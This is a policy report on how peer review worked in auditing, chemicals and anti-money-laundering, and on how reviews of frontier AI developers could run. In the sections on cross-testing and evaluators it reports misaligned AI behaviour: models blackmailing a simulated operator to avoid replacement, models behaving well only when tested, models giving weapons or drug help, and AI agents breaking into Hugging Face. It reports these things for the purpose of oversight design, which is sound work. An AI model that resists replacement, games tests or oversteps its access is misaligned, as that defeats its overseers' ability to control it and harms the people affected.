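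After accounting scandals in the 1970s, American audit firms set up a peer review programme under their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Any firm that audited companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, had to be reviewed every three years. Firms with only private clients could choose to be reviewed.

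Hilary and Lennox studied 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003 in *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005). In 914 of them, the firm under review chose another audit firm as its reviewer. The AICPA prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no cases of this. Associations of accounting firms carried out another 73 reviews, and the AICPA appointed the team for the remaining 14.

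The reviewers assessed both adequacy (whether a firm's quality control system was well designed) and compliance (whether the firm followed it). They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, but they did not directly test whether the firm's audits had reached the right conclusions. A firm that expected the questions could prepare its staff and tidy its files. The AICPA also barred reviewers from examining any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which excluded some of the most informative files.

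The AICPA then made the reviewers' opinions public. Hilary and Lennox compared the opinions with the number of SEC-registered clients each firm won and lost over the next twelve months.

| Opinion | Meaning | Firms | Average net change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
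| Modified or adverse | Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

The averages can mislead because the typical firm in the sample had 25 staff and one SEC-registered client, so counts of firms are clearer. Of the 41 firms with the worst opinions, 12 lost clients on balance, 2 gained and 27 stayed the same. Of the 453 with clean opinions, 60 gained and 29 lost. Most firms in both groups had no net change.

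Hilary and Lennox found good evidence that clients learned something new from the reviews, rather than leaving auditors they already knew were poor. In the year before each opinion, there was no link between the opinion and the movement of clients. Hilary and Lennox also separated weaknesses a client could have noticed, such as a missing disclosure in the accounts, from those hidden inside the firm. Only the hidden weaknesses predicted a loss of clients.

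The opinions also matched an outside measure of quality. The SEC had taken action over misleading accounts audited by 33 of the firms, and firms with clean opinions were less likely to be among those 33.

Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they had offices within 50 or 150 miles of each other. Competitors may know better where to look, or may enjoy finding fault. Either way, a firm that was free to choose its reviewer could expect a more favorable opinion from a non-competitor, and clients may have mistaken some of those favorable opinions for signs of quality.

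The study measured whether clients believed the reviews, not whether audits improved afterwards. Firms with weaknesses had to write to the AICPA explaining how they would fix them, and none disputed its reviewer's findings. Hilary and Lennox take the lack of disputes as evidence that the weaknesses were real, but it could also mean that reviewers reported only what a colleague would readily admit.

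### Why Congress replaced the auditors' scheme

After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 without waiting for the study. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors took over the review of auditors with SEC-registered clients. Firms with only private clients stayed under peer review. The PCAOB speech *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession* describes this as the last stage of a long move from a hands-off policy, to oversight negotiated with the profession, and then to oversight by law.

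The old scheme had few defenders by then. The Public Oversight Board, which had overseen it, wrote in 2002 that many people saw peer review as "you scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". A former SEC chairman told the Senate that the process was "too incestuous".

Hilary and Lennox's sample doesn't prove that Congress made a mistake. They excluded Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, because its review finished as the scandal was breaking, and their sample includes only seven national firms among hundreds of small practices. Reviews can sort small firms fairly well and still miss a disaster at a very large one. Frontier AI developers are few and large, so the gap in evidence about large firms matters more for them.

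The government inspectors who replaced peer reviewers in accounting have some of the same limitations. They also interview staff and read documents, and they give firms notice before they arrive. *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (LSE Business Review, 2016) notes that people often describe the change as giving up expertise to gain independence, because they think government inspectors know less about accounting than working auditors do. Hilary and Lennox left open which group would find more problems.

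### Chemicals: a code that companies graded themselves on

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's reputation was already falling, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

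Responsible Care was barely a form of peer review in the 1990s. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, with no outside check required. The codes also listed things companies had to do without setting targets for the results. One code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

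King and Lenox examined whether members of Responsible Care reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They had unusually good data because American law requires large plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals every year. The data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

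A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they first weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity:

E = Σ (w × e)

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w is its weight, which they took from official limits on accidental spills. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then worked out how much a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit in that year (E*), and subtracted it:

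relative emissions = E − E*

A positive figure means the plant is dirtier than expected for its size and products. King and Lenox averaged these figures for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the 1990s. They advise caution about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

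The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, but the rate of improvement rose after 1990 mostly among companies outside Responsible Care. Members carried on at about their earlier pace. The industry-wide figure alone could have made the programme look like a great success. Finding the difference required comparing members with non-members, which nobody can do for INPO.

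King and Lenox also found that the companies that joined included large and well-known ones, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, and companies that were dirtier than others in the same line of business. They explain this through two problems familiar from insurance. In adverse selection, poor performers join because membership makes them look like everyone else. In moral hazard, members make less effort once membership protects them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation while others pay for it.

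The study has limits. Careful members might have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier. If so, their slower progress might only mean that they had less left to clean up. The study also measures routine pollution, whereas the event that most damaged the industry's reputation was an accident. Accidents are too rare to measure yearly, so Responsible Care could have made them less likely without King and Lenox noticing.

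The industry later added outside checks. An industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a new management system had replaced the codes and that members now faced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, called the programme's move to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving the programme. If that is right, two academics using public data helped bring about a change that years of self-assessment had not. Like the old codes, however, certification of a management system covers a company's practices and not its emissions. King and Lenox's figures stop in 1996, so they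 can't show whether the outside checks reduced emissions.

### Financial crime: states that rate each other in public

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, applies peer review to countries. It assesses them against forty recommendations for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Regional bodies use the same recommendations to review countries that don't belong to FATF, so almost every country faces an evaluation.

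The assessors are officials from other countries, typically lawyers, financial supervisors and law enforcement staff, and a permanent secretariat supports them. They study the reviewed country's laws, visit it to question officials and banks, and write a draft that the government can reply to. The member countries then debate the draft before FATF publishes it.

FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. The first set grades the country's rules against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. The second set measures whether the system works in practice, for instance whether prosecutors bring laundering cases and courts confiscate the money. A country that passes excellent laws but never uses them can score well on the first set and badly on the second.

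A country with poor ratings normally gets time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF can put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list, and agree an action plan with its government. The country stays on the list until assessors have visited and confirmed that it has carried out the plan. For the most serious cases, FATF has a second list and can call on its members to take countermeasures.

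FATF doesn't fine anyone. The grey list does economic harm through foreign banks and investors, who may ask more questions about payments to and from a listed country, charge more, or decline the business. This harm is hard to measure because listed countries often have other economic problems that would deter investors anyway. But a government that fears it has a reason to act, even if its officials feel no shame about being listed.

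A government that completes its plan has changed its laws and procedures, so being on FATF's list can clearly accompany changes in conduct. Nobody can observe the total amount of money laundered, so we don't know whether criminals then launder less. Unlike a company in a voluntary scheme, a country can't escape the list by leaving the organisation, because FATF can list countries that were never members.

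### What the effective schemes had in common

| | INPO | Audit peer review | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | INPO staff and people from other plants | Usually another audit firm | The company itself | Officials from other countries |
| Benchmark | Standards the industry helped to write | Professional standards on quality control | Codes that set no level of results | Forty recommendations and a test of results |
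| Who sees the result | Members, insurer, sometimes the regulator | Anyone | The trade association | Anyone |
| After a bad result | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible NRC action | Loss of clients | Gentle encouragement | A plan of action, possible listing |
| What the evidence shows | Safer plants, but no comparison group | Clients responded; effect on audits unknown | No faster improvement than non-members | Changes in law; effect on crime unknown |

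In every scheme except Responsible Care, someone other than the reviewed party examined the evidence, and the findings reached people or organizations with their own reasons to act on them. These were clients choosing an auditor, the insurer and the NRC for nuclear plants, and foreign banks for countries. A client who dropped a badly rated auditor, for example, did so to protect itself.

Publication was one way to get findings to people who could act on them, but INPO's ratings reached the insurer and the chief executives without being published. Responsible Care's self-assessments went to an association that wasn't prepared to act on them. Publishing them might not have helped much, since nobody had checked whether they were true.

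King draws similar conclusions from a wider set of programmes. He writes that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from campaigning organisations, and check compliance impartially. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that regimes work less well when verification or enforcement is weak. They expect an industry-run certification scheme for AI security to achieve only medium-low compliance, since a developer that stayed out would risk little more than its reputation. These conclusions are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the four cases.

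The differences came from what a member stood to lose by leaving, not from whether membership was compulsory. Nuclear operators had to belong to INPO to buy insurance from the industry's insurer, and an audit firm that left its programme could no longer serve SEC-registered clients. Chemical companies also had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in their trade association, but a company outside the association could still sell chemicals.

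The firms that volunteered in accounting differed from those that volunteered in chemicals. Accounting firms that chose to join were less likely to get unfavourable opinions than firms that had no choice, whereas chemical companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Some of this may be due to other differences, for example if accounting firms with only private clients do simpler audits that are easier to get right. But it is also what one would expect if companies consider how joining would affect them. Good firms gain from joining when reviewers inspect their work and publish the findings, while bad firms have reason to stay away. Companies with something to hide benefit most from membership when nobody checks.

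## How a review of an AI developer would run

Nobody seems to have published a full plan for applying the open method to AI developers, so the cycle below was put together for this report. It follows the EU's steps and fills them in with arrangements that AI companies and researchers have already tried or proposed.

### The open method's steps, applied to developers

| Step | In the open method | For AI developers |
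|---|---|---|
| Goals | The Commission proposes guidelines and ministers adopt them | Developers agree on shared goals, such as finishing tests for severe risks before any release |
| Indicators | Employment rates, school results | Facts a reviewer can check, such as the share of releases whose tests finished in time |
| Own report | Each government describes how it applied the guidelines | Each developer describes how it met the goals, with dates |
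| Evidence | Government reports and official statistics | Company records, logs and staff interviews |
| Meeting | A host presents a policy it considers a success | Reviewers question the developer on points they choose |
| Draft | EU officials and national representatives compare the countries | Reviewers write a draft finding on each goal |
| Reply | Ministers can press for milder wording | The developer corrects factual errors and may add a rebuttal |
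| Publication | The Joint Employment Report and recommendations | The findings, with the developer's reply |
| Follow-up | The next national report | The developer says what it will change, and the reviewers check |

Of all the parts of the EU's review process, the evidence would have to change most for AI developers. EU reviewers start with figures from statistical offices, such as unemployment counts, which governments can't easily manipulate. No such office records the safety tests that AI companies run, so reviewers would have to look inside the company to find out whether a test took place.

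A developer that could choose its own subject, as an EU host does, would present its best-run test. If the session ended in a grade, a developer whose model behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested would not volunteer that to the others. It might help to hold a closed meeting about methods, with no ratings, and a separate questioning session for the review itself. Staff may still worry that what they admit in the closed meeting will come up in the review.

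The developer's reply should be limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Under that rule, a developer could show that the reviewers had the date of a test wrong, but it couldn't negotiate over whether the test was good enough.

Anthropic and METR have already gone through much of this cycle. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It also gave METR unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote an updated review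 to cover the changes and promised another if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. METR (2026) published both versions, with an appendix on their differences. The process involved only one reviewer and one company, and had no shared benchmark or rating, but readers can see METR's opinion and how the exchange changed it.

The exchange was slow by the standards of AI. METR published its review of the February report in May. METR's list of updates dates its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report to 20 October and 5 November. The list also includes a pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, before either review. An EU review that arrives three months late still describes much the same labour market, but a review of an AI developer may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

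### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies compete in a way that labour ministries don't. Denmark loses nothing if Portugal copies its scheme for training unemployed people, but a developer that explains how it tests a model may reveal how it built the model. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that, to judge the risk, reviewers sometimes need information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Peer review in the strict sense would be harder still, because staff from one developer would be reading another's logs.

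A developer can also leave the review process more easily than an EU government can. A government that ignores a recommendation stays in the EU, and next year's report will still cover it. If a developer declines to renew its agreement with the reviewers, they can report only on public documents.

A minister with bad employment figures faces pressure partly from voters, whereas a developer's chief executive answers to a board and investors, who may prefer an early release to a good review. Customers can put pressure on a developer by leaving, as some clients of badly rated audit firms did, but most of the people a severe accident would hurt are not customers and can't do this.

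Developers also have no Commission above them to keep the review cycle going when members lose interest. If they set up a body to do this, it would depend on them for access and probably for money.

Developers are easier to review than governments when the question is compliance. Checking whether a company ran a test before a release is much simpler than determining whether the EU's employment process created jobs, because a test happens on a particular date and the company should have records of it. Reviewing whether a safety framework is adequate, however, is as hard as judging the EU's process, and there are far fewer outcomes to count.

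### The nearest thing to a national report

AI companies already write something like a national report under the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code. The questionnaire covers how they identify and manage risks, inform the public, govern themselves, label AI-made content, support safety research and serve wider social interests. Organisations take part voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers.

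Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese technology companies and some much smaller firms. OECD analysts compared these self-reported answers later in 2025. They found that adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) was common, while methods for labelling AI-made content were at an earlier stage.

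The OECD has since tried out a new version of the questionnaire. In one report from the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation answers only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. A reviewer can't tell from this which incidents it considered or what it did differently afterwards. The organisation's answer on metrics is fuller. It lists the frequency of flagged outputs, quality scores and performance differences between demographic groups, along with expert judgement and stakeholder feedback, and refers readers to its other publications for some of the details.

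Answers like these give reviewers a list of claims to check, much as the national reports do in the EU. For a review of safety frameworks, the questions would have to be narrower. Reviewers could usefully ask for the date the company finished its biological risk tests for each model it released that year, and the date of each release. A company could still lie, but a vague answer would be much more obvious.

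### What reviewers would ask to see

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design for checking such claims. It breaks a compliance review into six questions, each with three levels of answer. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper appeared.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
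|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| What can they see? | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical information |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a full list of controls |
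| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What must wait if the company fails? | Nothing | Certain actions, until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in key areas |
| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The kinds of information in the second row greatly affect what a review can find. Structural information covers how a company intends to govern itself. A reviewer can get it from public documents and organisation charts, which might show that a safety committee exists. Procedural information, such as internal reports, might show what the committee is supposed to do before a release. Operational information comes partly from interviews, in which a member might mention that the committee last met after the release. Technical information includes monitoring systems and code, which could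 show what the company tested. A minimalist review could therefore give a clean result to a company that is well organised on paper but skipped its tests.

Homewood and colleagues suggest controls because frameworks are often too loose to check directly. If a framework promises "thorough" testing before release, two reviewers can read the same records and disagree on whether the company kept its promise. A control turns the promise into something specific they can check for, such as a test report signed by a named employee for every released model. Another approach is to rate how mature each process is, so that a company with an established testing routine scores above one that improvises each time.

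Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews take up managers' time and that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, though they cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Security is the more serious objection. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for two decades, but the theft of one frontier model's weights could do more harm than most of those incidents. Companies can reduce the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, splitting sensitive material among several reviewers and keeping some documents in a guarded room.

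The design fits peer review badly in two ways. Reviews are yearly, but a developer may revise its framework several times between them. Each company also picks its own answers to the six questions. Suppose one developer chooses the minimalist review and passes, while another chooses the comprehensive one and fails on two controls. The second may well be the safer company, but anyone comparing the results would conclude the opposite. Developers who want comparable ratings would have to agree on one design.

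### How much a reviewer can conclude

Readers also need to know how much a reviewer had to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the reviewer relies on | What the reviewer can speak to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
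| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | Whether the company has deceived the reviewer about anything important | Not yet feasible |

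Suppose a developer says that a model refused every request for help with a biological weapon. A reviewer at AAL-1 could report that the results the company supplied support the claim, and perhaps repeat some of the tests. At AAL-2, the reviewer could also look at results the company hadn't selected and ask who decides what happens when a model fails. The reviewer could rule out the possibility that the company had prepared a different model for the tests only at AAL-4.

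Nobody can yet carry out a review at the two highest levels, so every review relies on some good faith. This is tolerable when the main worry is an honest mistake, but much less so when a company has a strong reason to cheat, such as when a bad finding would delay its most valuable product.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when any of them is no longer met, because a company may change a model, or the software around it, within days of a review. They would combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Both kinds of review would be easier if reviewers already worked on site at the company.

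### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting access to a developer, close to an employee's. Earlier visits were much shorter. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

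Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. Anthropic said they would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The accord requires less than the two chief executives had promised, because a company could meet its terms without giving an auditor an employee's access.

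Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun work. The six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic notes that it will generally try to share such details when an assessment needs them. Apart from these limits, employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks.

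An evaluator's access and its freedom to publish both depend on which of three tiers it is in. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or end their stay, and Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. On 5 November METR published a report from the embedded work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had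 found most informative.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
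| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish findings |

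OpenAI says that assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

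Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the subjects they will investigate, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise. That seems right, because the assessors have to clear their conversations with staff in advance, which few employees have to do.

How much the limits matter depends on what the assessor wants to know. Somebody testing whether a model hides its intentions needs the model, its training records and plenty of computing power, but probably doesn't need Slack messages. A compliance reviewer might learn more from a week of those messages than from the model, since they could show that a manager cut a test short. OpenAI says the four pilots examine models, tests and monitoring, so they could all succeed without anyone finding out whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. METR's agreement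 with Anthropic is better suited to that question because it covers the company's practices as well as its models.

### Checking whether one test took place

A compliance reviewer might have to check a claim that OpenAI made in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but assessors can receive a model without finishing a test of it, and a framework that promises outside testing before release would require the test. A reviewer would have to establish five things.

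| Question | Documents | Logs | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer promise this test? | The framework in force on the release date; the contract with the tester | The framework's revision history | Staff who wrote the promise |
| Did the test run? | The test plan and results | Records of test runs; the tester's own record of its use of the model | The people who ran it, on both sides |
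| Did it use the model that went on sale? | The report's description of the model | Identifiers of the tested and released versions | The engineer who prepared the release |
| Did it finish in time? | The dated report | Time stamps of the last test run and the release | The release manager |
| Did the people who approved the release know the result? | Minutes and the approval memo | The date on which they received the report | Committee members, including any who objected |

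A company could answer the third question incorrectly without meaning to. Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have begun testing it, so the tested version and the released one may differ. Engineers can check by comparing the two versions' checksums, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. If even one number in the model's weights changes, the checksum will almost certainly change too. Matching checksums show that the weights are the same, but they don't cover filters and other safeguards outside the weights, so the reviewer should also ask about those.

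The fourth question depends on what counts as a release. A company's staff may use a model for weeks before the public can, and selected customers may get access in between. METR has warned that models can be dangerous before public deployment. If the company promises in its framework to test a model "before deployment" without saying which deployment, the reviewer should report the gap for each stage instead of choosing the date that suits the company.

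The tester's own records are especially valuable because the developer doesn't control them. An employee could change the date on an internal file, but would find it much harder to change the tester's emails and usage records to match. Reviewers should also interview people separately, including some the developer did not suggest. The engineer who ran the test may remember that it stopped two days early, while the release manager may never have heard about it.

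If all the records agree, the reviewer can say with reasonable confidence that the company kept its promise. The test itself could still be a poor one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings other than the ones tested.

If the last test run came after the release, the developer broke its promise, whatever the result. If the tester had only an early version, the finding depends on the wording of the framework, which the reviewer should quote. If the records are missing, the reviewer can't tell whether the developer lost the logs or never ran the test, and should report that the claim could not be confirmed. This would give the developer a good reason to keep its logs next time.

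## Who should do the reviewing

A good reviewer would understand how a developer works, have access to its records, keep its secrets and have nothing to gain from the result. No existing group meets all these conditions. Staff of rival developers know the work best, but they compete with the company they would judge. Government institutes have no product to sell, but a developer can refuse to show them a model.

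| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Access so far | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of rival developers | Best practical knowledge of building frontier models | They compete with the developer, and may expect a review in return | Released models | High, since the reviewer works for a competitor |
| A standing industry body | Can hire from its members | Depends on who funds it and who votes | None yet | Moderate, since it would hold several developers' secrets |
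| Independent evaluators | Strong on testing models, less proven on checking company procedures | No competing product, but they need the developer's invitation | From test access to something close to an employee's | Moderate, since they may work for several developers |
| Government institutes | Varies with funding | No commercial stake, but they answer to politicians | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Low towards rivals, though the state learns what the model can do |

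### Staff of rival developers

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published their results on the same day. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests.

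Anthropic looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety tests. It relied heavily on simulated situations, such as one where a model handling a company's email discovers that the company is about to replace it. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse on misuse and sometimes gave detailed help with making drugs or biological weapons. Every model except o3 had some problem with flattery. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced.

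OpenAI tested whether the Claude models put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, made up facts, schemed, or gave in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules). The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made up more facts.

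Both companies evaluated models, not safety frameworks. Anthropic learned that GPT-4.1 would help with some dangerous requests, but not whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework when it released the model. The companies also published their results late, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.

The exercise provides a little evidence on whether rivals can be fair. Anthropic publicly rated two of OpenAI's models at least as highly as its own, which a company that only wanted to damage a competitor wouldn't do. But Anthropic also knew that OpenAI was about to publish results on Claude, which gave it a reason to be polite, so we can't tell from one exchange whether the ratings were honest or just courteous.

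Among the auditors that Hilary and Lennox studied, competitors were the harsher reviewers, but the profession banned reciprocal reviews, in which two firms review each other. Either firm could retaliate against a harsh report or reward a mild one. A one-way arrangement removes this incentive to be lenient. If Anthropic reviewed OpenAI, OpenAI reviewed Google DeepMind and Google DeepMind reviewed Anthropic, no company would review its own reviewer. But with so few companies, all three could still agree informally to go easy on one another.

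A company that reviews a rival's model can also lose access to it. TechCrunch reported that shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. Disputes like this are likely to recur, because a company that studies a rival's model closely enough to find its weaknesses may also learn how to copy its strengths.

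Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, proposed a much larger version in September 2026. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he wants xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies to let competitors test their models before release. The competitors would use a test harness, software that runs a set of tests on a model and records the results. Musk compared the current system to marking one's own homework. He conceded his proposal might not be perfect but thought competitors would be far more likely to find problems. He said the other companies hadn't agreed to it.

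His proposal has an important advantage over the 2025 exercise, because a warning before release can still prevent harm. It would also be harder to carry out. Eight companies each testing one new model from every other company would need 56 tests per round, and nine would need 72. Testers would see what an unreleased model could do months before customers did, and American and Chinese companies would be sharing this information with one another when their governments already worry about AI secrets crossing the border.

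Rivals might also raise false alarms to delay a competitor's launch. With a shared test harness, a neutral party can check such a claim quickly by rerunning the test that supposedly failed. There is no equally quick way to check a rival's claim that a company has a poor safety culture. Rivals are therefore better suited to testing models than to judging whether a framework is adequate.

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a narrower deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour in each other's commercial models, without keeping any of the data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal would exclude unreleased models, and that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised it before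 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both accounts rely on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The terms would protect trade secrets but would give up the early warning that makes Musk's proposal attractive.

### Independent evaluators and government institutes

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research don't sell frontier models, so a developer loses less by showing its records to them than to a competitor. Apollo's researchers know how to test whether a model is deceiving its overseers, but an accounting firm probably has more experience checking whether a committee met on the date in its minutes. A compliance review needs both skills, which is why Homewood and colleagues paired accounting firms with AI specialists in their more ambitious designs.

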